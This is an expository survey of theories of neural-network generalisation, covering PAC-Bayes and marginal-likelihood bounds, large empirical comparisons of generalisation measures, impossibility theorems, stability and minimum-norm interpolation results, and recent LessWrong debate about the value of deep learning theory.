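This is the PAC-Bayes bound for a prior restricted to one set of models, here the random weights that fit S. Leaving out small terms, the average risk of a random fitting network is at most

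1 − P(S)^(1/n)

If the training examples are added one at a time, P(S) is the product, over all n examples, of the chance that a random network which fits the earlier examples also gets the next one right. If that chance were always 90%, P(S) would be 0.9ⁿ and the bound would be 10%. In practice the chance usually rises as examples are added. The bound is a kind of average over the whole learning process, so it tends to exceed the final error.

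P(S) depends on the labels. Any setting of the weights gives the n images exactly one labelling, so the probabilities of all possible labellings add to 1. With ten classes there are 10ⁿ labellings, so the average P(S) over random labels is 10^(−n). The bound is then at least 90% on average, as it should be for random labels. True labels can have a far higher probability if they follow a pattern that random networks often produce.

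For 10,000 examples and a bound of 10%, P(S) would be about 10^(−458), which is far too small to estimate by sampling random networks. Zhang and Louis found that this bound reflects how hard a dataset is to learn. They calculated P(S) by replacing the random network with a Gaussian process, which makes the calculation possible but leaves out feature learning.

The bound applies to weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so it covers SGD only if SGD behaves like such a draw. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD nearly does. Pakman and colleagues say this argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers, and doesn't directly apply to practical networks.

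Training settings can also change accuracy substantially without changing any such bound. When Geiping and colleagues trained their ResNet on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, SGD reached 84.32% accuracy with its default settings and 90.07% after tuning. The architecture and images were the same in both cases, so the marginal-likelihood bound would also be the same, although the untuned network made 58% more errors.

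## Experiments that compare generalisation measures on the same networks

Two networks with the same architecture and training images have the same marginal-likelihood bound, but they can differ in numbers computed from their trained weights, such as the weights' size, margin or sharpness. Theorists have proposed dozens of these numbers as generalisation measures, some taken from proved bounds and others supported only by experiments. Most of the bounds are vacuous for real networks, but the measures might still rank networks correctly. To test this, researchers train many networks, compute each measure for all of them, and check whether higher values go with larger generalisation gaps.

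### Ranking thousands of networks

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the measure and the gap put the pair in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and τ is the average over all pairs. For example, networks A, B and C might have gaps of 10, 14 and 20 percentage points, and a measure might give them the values 3, 8 and 5. The measure orders A correctly relative to B and C, but it ranks B above C, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, a reversed one −1, and an unrelated one about 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds in this example.

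Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. They computed more than 40 generalisation measures.

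They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason.

A measure can get a high τ by capturing only the effect of one setting on generalisation. Deeper networks in this collection generalised better, so a measure that recorded only depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting. They averaged the results over all groups and then over the seven settings, and called this average Ψ. The measure that records only depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

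| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Steps taken to reach a training loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
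| Spread of the batch gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness did best. The measure in the table is the smallest change to the weights, in proportion to their size, that raises the training error to 10%. It ordered 74% of all pairs correctly. By Ψ, it did slightly better than the true gap with a little noise added, though this is partly because changing a single setting often moved the gap by only a few points.

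The spectral bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, ordered only 23% of pairs correctly. Its correlation with the gap was negative for all seven settings. Deeper networks, for example, had larger products of norms but smaller gaps, and increasing dropout usually reduced the gap while the norms grew. The number of weights was also negatively correlated with the gap, as we would expect if larger networks generalise better.

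The margin correlated with generalisation in the expected direction, but only weakly. This was the raw margin at the network's output, which varies little when every network is stopped at about the same training loss.

Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 had smaller generalisation gaps, which seems to contradict the slogan "train faster, generalize better". But dropout and small batches both slow this phase of training and improve generalisation in other ways. The stability bound for SGD limits how much extra steps can harm generalisation, and doesn't imply that slower training must generalise worse when other settings change too.

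Jiang and colleagues used fairly small convolutional networks for classifying images, and they acknowledge that these networks don't represent the models in commercial use. The method would also need changing for a language model trained in one pass over its data, because the generalisation gap is then close to zero and there is little to rank.

### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still fail consistently in some cases. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored each measure by its worst case. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in one setting, such as networks with three and four layers. They trained ten networks from different random seeds for each set-up, which gave 100 comparisons per pair, and counted how often a measure wrongly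 predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. They discarded pairs of set-ups whose gaps differed by no more than random noise.

One experiment tested 24 measures on two datasets, using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure failed completely for at least one change of settings, getting the direction of the change in generalisation wrong with every random seed.

This standard is harsh, since a measure that was right for 99% of the changes could still get the worst possible score, so the pattern of failures is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although some products of norms grew with the data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did best when only the step size changed. Most measures failed to predict the effect of depth in most cases. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness, one of the better ones,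 worked well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 changes in width affected the gap by more than noise.

Jiang and colleagues found several measures that tracked the effect of depth on generalisation on CIFAR-10, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance on average. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, whereas none in the later one did, and the range of sizes also differed. How well a measure ranks networks therefore depends a good deal on which networks a study includes.

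### A competition to predict the gap

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of a contest that invited anyone to propose a better measure. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned a single value. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two with the same architecture and regularisation could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy. The score measured how much information the order of two networks' values gives about the order of their generalisation gaps, once some of the training settings are known. The final ranking used four collections of networks that the entrants had not seen.

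Natekar and Sharma (2020) won, and explain their method in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their measure is the product of two numbers:

- The Davies–Bouldin index measures how well the classes separate inside the network. For two classes, it adds the spread of each class around its own centre and divides by the distance between the centres. A low value means tight clusters that are far apart.
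- The error on blended images shows whether the network still recognises a class when two training images of that class are averaged pixel by pixel.

This product scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 on the four final collections, where 100 would be perfect. On a public collection of networks trained on house numbers, it scored 32.1, compared with 15.9 for a sharpness measure and 5.1 for the product of spectral norms divided by the margin. On a public collection trained on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.0, although the 25.9 also came from CIFAR-10 networks. No single measure was best on every collection. The margin computed on blended images scored 47.3 on the house numbers, higher than the winning product, but did worse than it on three of the four final collections.

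The winning measure is also less useful as an explanation than as a predictor. Blended images are a rough substitute for new images of the same class, so measuring the error on them is close to testing the network on held-out data. The clustering index is more closely related to margin theory, but no theorem links it to the generalisation gap.

### Measures that change when the test error does not

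Rankings ignore how much a measure changes. Zhang and Louis examined the size of these changes by varying one training setting at a time and comparing the effect on each measure with the effect on test error. Their main example is the path norm, the best of the norm-based measures in the table above. For a ReLU network without constant terms, we can calculate it by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, squaring these products, adding them up and taking the square root. An equivalent method is to square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root. The path norm doesn't change when we multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number. For the model f(x) = abx, it is |ab|, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a path norm of 1, although their sharpness differs fiftyfold.

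Zhang and Louis divide the path norm by the square root of the number of training examples. They computed it for a 50-layer ResNet trained on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST:

| Optimiser and step size | Path norm | Trend with more data |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ at first | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ at first | falls about ten-thousandfold |

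The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, they made the task harder by replacing more and more of the labels with wrong ones. With SGD at a step size of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels grew, but at a step size of 0.1 it rose. The two step sizes could therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

They suspect that implicit bias is responsible. They had shown that in linear regression, a given norm of the solution can level off or keep changing as the data grow, depending on which norm training minimises. Changing the optimiser may cause a similar switch in a deep network.

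A widely used PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the size of the weights with the noise they can tolerate, was less sensitive to the optimiser. However, its values were nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is far harder than MNIST and its test error falls more slowly with more data. The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the three datasets correctly.

The path norm's millionfold change is an extreme case, and many measures are much less fragile than it suggests. Zhang and Louis also calculated how much each measure typically differs between two networks whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. The typical factor was 2.9 for the path norm, 1.7 for the PAC-Bayes measure, 1.2 for the inverse margin and 1.09 for a PAC-Bayes measure that adjusts the noise to the size of each weight. The product of spectral norms varied far more, with a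 typical factor of more than 10²⁸. Zhang and Louis point out that stability alone doesn't make a measure useful, because the number of weights is perfectly stable but predicts generalisation badly.

They discuss three objections to their criticism. One is that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because that choice affects which solution training finds. They agree, but only where changing the optimiser also affects the network's predictions or test error. This reply is less convincing for the comparison of SGD and Adam, since two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes and may have reached that error for different reasons.

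Another objection is that newer measures already correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis respond that they tested several corrected versions and still found reversals, and they ask authors to report such tests routinely. Their results partly support the objection, since adjusting the noise to each weight reduced the typical variation from 67% to 9%.

The remaining objection is that the marginal-likelihood bound, their standard of comparison, may be stable only because it leaves out the optimiser and feature learning. They accept this and describe the bound as a calibration tool. If the bound stopped tracking test error on some task while a measure based on trained weights still tracked it, they would count that in favour of the weight-based measure.

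### What a correlation shows about causes

Suppose that raising the dropout rate lowers both a network's sharpness and its generalisation gap. Sharpness and the gap would then be correlated whether the lower sharpness reduced the gap or dropout reduced each separately.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases by testing how much information a measure adds about the gap when one or two of the settings are already known. A measure that only reflected depth would add nothing once depth was known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sharpness measure scored 0.054 in its worst case, about the same as the true gap with 5 points of noise. The spectral bound scored 0.036 even though its correlation with the gap had the wrong sign, because the test ignores direction. Much of the bound's information came from depth. The test can't establish cause, since some combination of three or more settings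 could still drive both the measure and the gap. It also can't hold all seven settings fixed, because then there would be no differences left to explain.

A more direct test would change the measure itself and check whether the generalisation gap changes with it. The obvious way is to add the measure to the training loss as a penalty, but a negative result is hard to interpret, because the penalty may make training harder or the optimiser may already have been keeping the measure low.

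We can test the effect of weight size more cleanly by rescaling the weights after training. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, whose error we can bound using the length of its trained weight vector. Doubling that vector changes the bound but none of the predicted labels. The length can still predict the error, because it is larger when the classes are close together, but it only reflects how hard the data are to separate.

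Zhang and Louis carried out a similar intervention on deep networks. If a network normalises the output of each layer, multiplying its weights by a positive number doesn't change the function it computes. They proved that, with a suitable schedule of growing step sizes and changing weight decay, the weights grow exponentially while the network computes the same function at every step as in an ordinary run. An extra 0.05% growth per step, for example, makes the weights about 22,000 times as large after 20,000 steps. In experiments on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed. The raw size of the weights therefore cannot be what makes these networks generalise, but measures unaffected by such rescaling could still play a causal role.

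### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some kinds of bound cannot be close to the true risk in every overparameterised setting, whatever measure they use. Researchers may still find a better measure, but it would not remove this limit on those kinds of bound.

Their first result covers any bound computed from the training sample and the trained model alone. Take a class of models that can label d images in every possible way, choose the true labelling at random, and draw a training sample of at most d/2 images. Now compare two algorithms that both fit the sample:

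- One always returns the same labelling, fixed in advance, and this happens to be the true one. Its risk is zero.
- The other returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample. At least half the images are missing from the sample, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its risk is at least about 25%.

In both cases, anyone computing the bound sees a random-looking labelling that fits the sample perfectly. Nothing in the sample or the model distinguishes the two cases, so no estimate can be within 12.5 points of the true risk in both. The random-label experiment had ruled out measures that ignore the labels, and this theorem also applies to measures that use the labels and the trained weights. It also limits rankings, because a measure would give the two models the same value despite their different generalisation gaps.

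Knowing the algorithm would solve the problem in this example, because when an algorithm always returns the same model, the training error is a reliable estimate of the risk. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved that knowing the algorithm isn't enough in general. Their proof uses parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain bits of an input is odd. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. When there are fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the sample.

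Suppose an algorithm prefers a certain family of parity functions and returns one of them whenever it fits the sample. If the true function is in the family, the algorithm can find it and have zero risk. If the true function is outside the family but a member fits the sample by chance, the algorithm returns that member and has a risk of 50%. The sample may be the same in both cases, so even someone who knows the algorithm completely can't tell which risk is correct. For a version with 11 possible labels, the risk is either 0 or 91%, and no estimate can be relied on to come within 45 points of the true risk more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two values.

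An algorithm that learns such a family well therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for every source of data. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound needs an explicit assumption, either that the data come from a restricted set of sources or that the algorithm cannot learn families like these. They recommend stating which assumption each new bound for overparameterised models relies on.

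The theorems cover all labellings that the class can produce, most of which look nothing like real labels, so they don't show that a bound must be loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues believe the results apply to many published bounds based on norms, sharpness and compression, but acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree, or may not think a bound needs to be tight everywhere. The theorems don't apply to testing on held-out data, because it uses additional examples.

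## Results that join the four explanations, and positions on which matters most

Some theorems that make assumptions about the data or the algorithm combine several of the four explanations, and their proofs show how one leads to another. These links are clearest for linear models.

### From margin to stability

Suppose that inputs have length at most D and that some boundary separates the whole source with margin γ. Train a linear model by minimising

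R_S(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w‖²

where R_S is the average hinge loss and μ is the strength of weight decay. Let ŵ be the weights that minimise this sum.

Replacing one training example changes only one term of R_S and leaves the weight decay term unchanged. The earlier proof for strongly convex losses therefore applies with L = D. The hinge loss on any example changes by at most 4D²/(μn), and the expected generalisation gap is no larger than this.

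The margin limits the empirical risk. Some vector v of length 1/γ has y⟨v, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every example, so its hinge loss is zero. Since ŵ minimises the sum, its total is no higher than that of v, which is μ/(2γ²). Adding the two limits gives

E[R(ŵ)] ≤ μ/(2γ²) + 4D²/(μn)

The bound is lowest at μ = 2√2 · γD/√n, where it equals 2√2 · D/(γ√n). In the perceptron example, this is 28%.

The same comparison with v shows that ŵ has length at most 1/γ. The class of linear models with weight vectors of at most this length has Rademacher complexity at most D/(γ√n), so a capacity argument gives the same rate. One-pass SGD also gives this rate, which may not be a coincidence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that a standard online gradient method, which uses each example once, approximately solves the same regularised problem in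 another form.

### Where stability works and uniform convergence fails

Capacity and stability give the same rate for linear classifiers, so we can't use those models to tell which explanation is more general. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separated the two using the problem of finding the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing.

The algorithm chooses a vector h of length at most 1. Each example is a point x and a list of its visible coordinates, and the loss is the distance from h to x over those coordinates. Suppose x is always zero and each coordinate is missing half the time. Then the best choice is h = 0, which has zero risk.

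With 20 examples and 2²⁰ (about a million) coordinates, the chance that some coordinate is missing from all 20 examples is about 63%. Let e be the vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Its training loss is 0 but its risk is ½, because half of all new examples show the coordinate. With infinitely many coordinates, such a vector exists for a sample of any size. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and an algorithm that only minimises the training loss may return e. Adding a small term to the loss makes the failure certain, because the training loss then has only one minimiser, and its risk is at least ½ although the best possible risk is at most 0.01.

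Weight decay solves the problem. The loss is convex and Lipschitz, so the stability proof applies in any number of dimensions, and the excess risk falls as 1/√n. There is still no uniform convergence, because the training loss of e remains far below its risk. Limiting the length of h in advance doesn't work, because the limit would have to shrink towards zero if every x is zero, but approach 1 if every x is the same vector of length 1. Weight decay therefore cannot be working here as an implicit limit on capacity.

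Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a problem learnable if some algorithm's risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible as n grows, at a rate that holds for every source of data. They also proved that a problem is learnable exactly when there is a stable algorithm whose training loss approaches the lowest possible. Uniform convergence is sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

The result favours stability less in classification, where every learnable problem also satisfies uniform convergence. Learnability here also requires success on every data distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs or text, so the result can't explain why a particular network generalises from 50,000 images when the same network can also fit random labels.

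### Why minimum-norm solutions make few mistakes

The stability bound 4D²/(μn) becomes useless as weight decay tends to zero, which is the case that matters for interpolation. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, analysed this case with a different argument, which resembles the perceptron proof.

Let ŵᵢ be the shortest weight vector that fits the first i examples exactly, so that ⟨ŵᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = yⱼ for each of them, where every label is +1 or −1. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds this vector if it starts from zero. Set ŵ₀ = 0. The main lemma is

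(yᵢ − ⟨ŵᵢ₋₁, xᵢ⟩)² = sᵢ² · ( ‖ŵᵢ‖² − ‖ŵᵢ₋₁‖² )

where sᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest combination of the earlier inputs. On the left is the squared error on an example that ŵᵢ₋₁ has not seen. The larger this error, the more the weights have to grow to fit the example.

To prove the lemma, let p be the part of xᵢ perpendicular to all the earlier inputs, so p has length sᵢ. Both ŵᵢ and ŵᵢ₋₁ fit the earlier examples, so their difference is perpendicular to the earlier inputs. The difference is also a combination of the inputs up to xᵢ, so it must be a multiple of p, c · p. Adding c · p changes the output on xᵢ by c · sᵢ², which must equal the error, so c is the error divided by sᵢ². Since ŵᵢ₋₁ is perpendicular to p, the squared length grows by c²sᵢ² by Pythagoras' theorem, and this equals the squared error divided by sᵢ².

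Now add up the lemma over all n examples. Each sᵢ is at most D, and the differences on the right add up to ‖ŵₙ‖². A wrong label means a squared error of at least 1, and so

number of mistakes ≤ D² · ‖ŵₙ‖²

Like the perceptron's limit of D²/γ², this limit requires no assumptions about probability and holds for examples in any order. It is never smaller than the perceptron's, because a vector w that fits every label exactly has y⟨w, x⟩ = 1 on every example, so its length is at least 1/γ.

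The i.i.d. assumption again enters only at the end. Since ŵᵢ₋₁ has not seen example i, its expected error there is its risk. Averaged over ŵ₀, …, ŵₙ₋₁, the chance of an error on a new example is therefore at most

D² · E[‖ŵₙ‖²] / n

At least one of these solutions satisfies the bound, and a model that averages the successive solutions satisfies nearly the same bound. For the final solution, Liang and Recht must also assume that the expected error never rises as examples are added, although double descent shows that it sometimes does.

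The bound is useful only if the squared length of the weights grows more slowly than n. It can't do so with random labels, because a model's expected squared error on a coin-toss label is at least 1 whatever it outputs, so the errors add up to at least n and the bound is at least 100%. With true labels, the weights may hardly grow. For example, Liang and Recht consider two classes whose centres lie at distance μ on either side of the origin (here μ no longer stands for weight decay), with noise of length about 1 around each centre. If μ = 1 and there are twice as many coordinates as examples, the limit on mistakes levels off at no more than 8 as n grows, which for 10,000 examples would be an average error of at most 0.08%.

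When labels are noisy, the bound fails the third test described earlier, that a bound should approach the lowest possible error. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new examples, but no model's expected squared error can be below 0.36. The bound therefore stays at 36% or more, however much data there is.

This proof uses all four explanations. It uses stability by testing each solution on an example left out of its training, and it follows the solution that gradient descent finds. It measures capacity by the length of the weights, which is at least the inverse of the margin. Liang and Recht state the result for kernel methods, so it also covers very wide networks while they behave like linear models, but not networks that learn new features.

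### Deep networks with the smallest weights

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, by El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, extends the analysis of minimum-norm solutions beyond linear models. It considers deep ReLU networks with no bias terms and a single output that fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly with the smallest possible weights. It proves that replacing one training example hardly changes such a network's output if some layer has a nearly rank-one weight matrix and the layers before it form a stable sub-network.

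A layer of rank one passes on a single number, s(x), multiplied by a fixed vector. Because the later layers have no constant terms, they can only rescale this number, by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. If one training example is replaced and the network is retrained, the old and new networks both fit an example (x₁, y₁) that they share, so in each of them the constant for the sign of s(x₁) is y₁/s(x₁). If s hardly changes, neither does this constant, as long as s(x₁) is not close to zero.

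Minimising the norm prevents s(x₁) from being too small. Suppose some network whose layers each have norm at most B fits the data. The layers of the minimum-norm network all have the same norm, which is then also at most B. Layers k to L can amplify a signal by at most B^(L−k+1), and the final output is +1 or −1, so s(x₁) must be at least 1/B^(L−k+1) in size. Small weights therefore guarantee a margin inside the network.

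If layer k has exactly rank one and the sub-network's output changes by at most ε, the full network's output changes by at most

(1 + 8B^(2L−k+1)) · ε

For B = 2, L = 8 and k = 7, the factor is 8,193, so the sub-network must be extremely stable for the theorem to guarantee anything about the whole network.

El Harzli and colleagues also give an example in which the first condition fails. A three-layer network is trained on the point (½, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, 1/10) with label −1. On inputs with no negative coordinates, the minimum-norm network computes 2x₁ − 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the coordinates of the input. If (¼, 0) replaces the first point, the network computes 4x₁ − 10x₂ instead. The sub-network, which depends only on x₂, stays the same, but the full network's output at (½, 0) doubles from 1 to 2. A stable sub-network therefore does not guarantee that the full network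 is stable. The instability here is mild, though, because the training set has only two points and the predicted label is correct both times.

The theorem's assumptions have very different support:

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| A network with bounded weights fits the data, however many examples there are | Assumed |
| Training finds the network with the smallest weights | Assumed |
| One layer has nearly rank one | Proved for very deep networks, observed in networks with eight layers |
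| The layers before it form a stable sub-network | Observed only |

El Harzli and colleagues support the second assumption with theorems on gradient descent in homogeneous networks. Those theorems guarantee only a stationary point, which need not have the smallest weights. The proof of the third assumption requires a very deep network. If B = 2 and a three-layer network fits the data, the proof needs about 209 layers to show that some layer is within 1% of rank one, by the theorem's measure. At that depth, the factor in the stability bound would exceed 2²⁰⁰.

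The experiments used fully connected networks of width 100, trained with weight decay on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to tell the first five classes from the rest. Later layers came close to rank one, and with more data the sub-networks and the full networks became more consistent at similar rates. But the networks being compared were trained on separate sets of images, so the experiments measured how much the result depends on the whole sample, rather than the effect of replacing one example in 10,000.

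### Errors that never reach test predictions

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Litman and Guo, drops the assumption of minimum norm and follows the network's outputs through training. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, and J the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. With the squared loss and very small steps, the weights move in the direction −Jᵀr. Training and test outputs can change only through this movement.

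Suppose that two training examples have the same input but opposite labels, +1 and −1. The network gives them the same output u, so its errors are u − 1 and u + 1. The common part, u, moves the weights until it reaches zero. The remaining parts, −1 and +1, pull the weights equally in opposite directions, so they cancel and stay in the training error. Litman and Guo call the directions of such errors the reservoir. They call the directions in which training lowers the loss the signal channel. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, even if J changes greatly during training. This result goes beyond neural tangent kernel theory, which keeps J fixed.

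However, the reservoir contains only errors that training leaves in place. Under the squared loss, a network that has fitted every label has no such errors, so the reservoir can't explain why a network that fits thousands of wrong labels still does well on new images.

Litman and Guo propose an explanation based on SGD. A real pattern pulls the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to the training time T. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √T. Noise in the training sample also pulls the weights consistently, but more weakly than a real pattern does, by a factor of order √n, or about 224 for 50,000 examples.

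The last step assumes algorithmic stability, specifically that replacing two training examples changes the relevant part of the average gradient by at most order 1/n. The theory therefore describes how stability would suppress noise, but doesn't show that a deep network is stable. The theory also requires the network's output to be a smooth function of its weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

Another theorem states that, under the squared loss, the change in test outputs over a training run is a fixed linear function of the change in training outputs. In one experiment, the kernel JJᵀ changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes. However, the function depends on the whole training run, and the theorem also holds for random labels, so it does not imply that the test outputs are correct.

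The theory also leads to a training rule. For a batch of b examples, Adam updates a weight only if the squared average of its gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1. Litman and Guo tested versions of this rule on three tasks:

- A network that solved a physical equation from noisy starting data reached a target error in 2.4 times fewer steps than with the best-tuned standard optimiser.
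- A two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from a quarter of all cases. It reached 95% accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450.
- A language model with half a billion weights trained on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer swapped in 30% of them. Its accuracy at picking the better answer rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

These results suggest that the rule helps when data are noisy or scarce. They are weaker evidence that the theory explains ordinary networks, because a rule that ignores inconsistent gradients could work for other reasons. None of the three tasks is image classification or language model pretraining, where most of the facts to be explained come from.

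### What a theory of generalisation should do

These results combine several explanations, and Hardt and Recht also think that more than one perspective is needed and that it is unclear what a successful theory should achieve. In their preface, they attribute much of recent progress to new ways of turning problems into pattern classification, and they give datasets a full chapter because theoretical courses tend to neglect them. On this view, a theory of algorithms and model classes covers only part of the subject.

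According to *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong contributor LawrenceC, Simon and colleagues want a theory they call learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would study training through a few overall quantities and predict what happens on average, whereas classical theory gives guarantees. They point to simple networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits of infinite width or depth, regularities such as scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between what different networks learn.

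Engineers could use an accurate prediction of a model's loss even without a guarantee. But a formula fitted to past runs doesn't explain why the loss on new text falls, whereas a bound can explain this even if it is numerically loose. Success with one kind of theory would therefore not make the other unnecessary.

LawrenceC doubts that learning mechanics has achieved much in practice. The main exception is μP, a method that lets engineers tune settings such as the step size on a small network and reuse them on a wider one. LawrenceC argues that even this can be derived from simple models without the full theory. A commenter replied that because advanced theory is difficult to apply to large language models, the missing piece may be a theory of data. No algorithm does well on all possible problems, so generalisation has to reflect some structure in the data. LawrenceC answered that it must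 equally reflect the learner, because a rock doesn't generalise however much data it is given.

LawrenceC criticises the classical programme most harshly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) describes theorists in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic that they could find a sense in which trained networks are simple and derive useful bounds from it. LawrenceC argues that the random-label experiment ended this hope for any measure that ignores the data.

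One commenter objected that a standard 2014 textbook already covered PAC-Bayes bounds and other methods that give different models in a class different guarantees. Theorists could have concluded from the experiment that SGD favours models that are simple by some measure they had yet to find. This objection is sound. Compression bounds also give different models different guarantees, and Wilson bases the opposite conclusion on them.

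Another exchange was about how patient to be with learning theory. Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on theories of wide networks, compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when no single tool explained the Sun but physicists eventually explained it by combining their tools. LawrenceC replied that physicists of that time already knew what the Sun was made of and how it produced energy, whereas learning theorists have only rudimentary ideas about how SGD produces capable networks.

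A few days later, LawrenceC softened this judgement in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, mainly because of mean-field theory. Like neural tangent kernel theory, it describes very wide networks, but it divides the sum over the m hidden units by m instead of √m. To change the output by about 1, each unit then has to move by about 1 instead of 1/√m, so the hidden units learn new features even in the limit of infinite width. Theorists worked this out for two-layer networks around 2018. Greg Yang's later work on deep networks built on this and on research into how signals travel through random networks, and it led to μP. LawrenceC had thought of μP as one person's achievement, but now saw it as the product of a research tradition.

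Despite this change of mind, LawrenceC still considers the random-label experiment and Nagarajan and Kolter's work "genuinely damning" for generalisation bounds based on uniform convergence and older PAC-Bayes methods, and thinks mean-field theory addresses different questions. This criticism is too broad for PAC-Bayes, given the non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks described earlier.

Commenters on the later post also disagreed about singular learning theory, which studies networks in which many settings of the weights give the same function. One suggested that it already explains generalisation, because simpler functions take up more of the space of weights. Others answered that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, and that SGD may behave differently. The theory also shows only that networks favour some functions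 over others, not that those functions are the right ones for real data.
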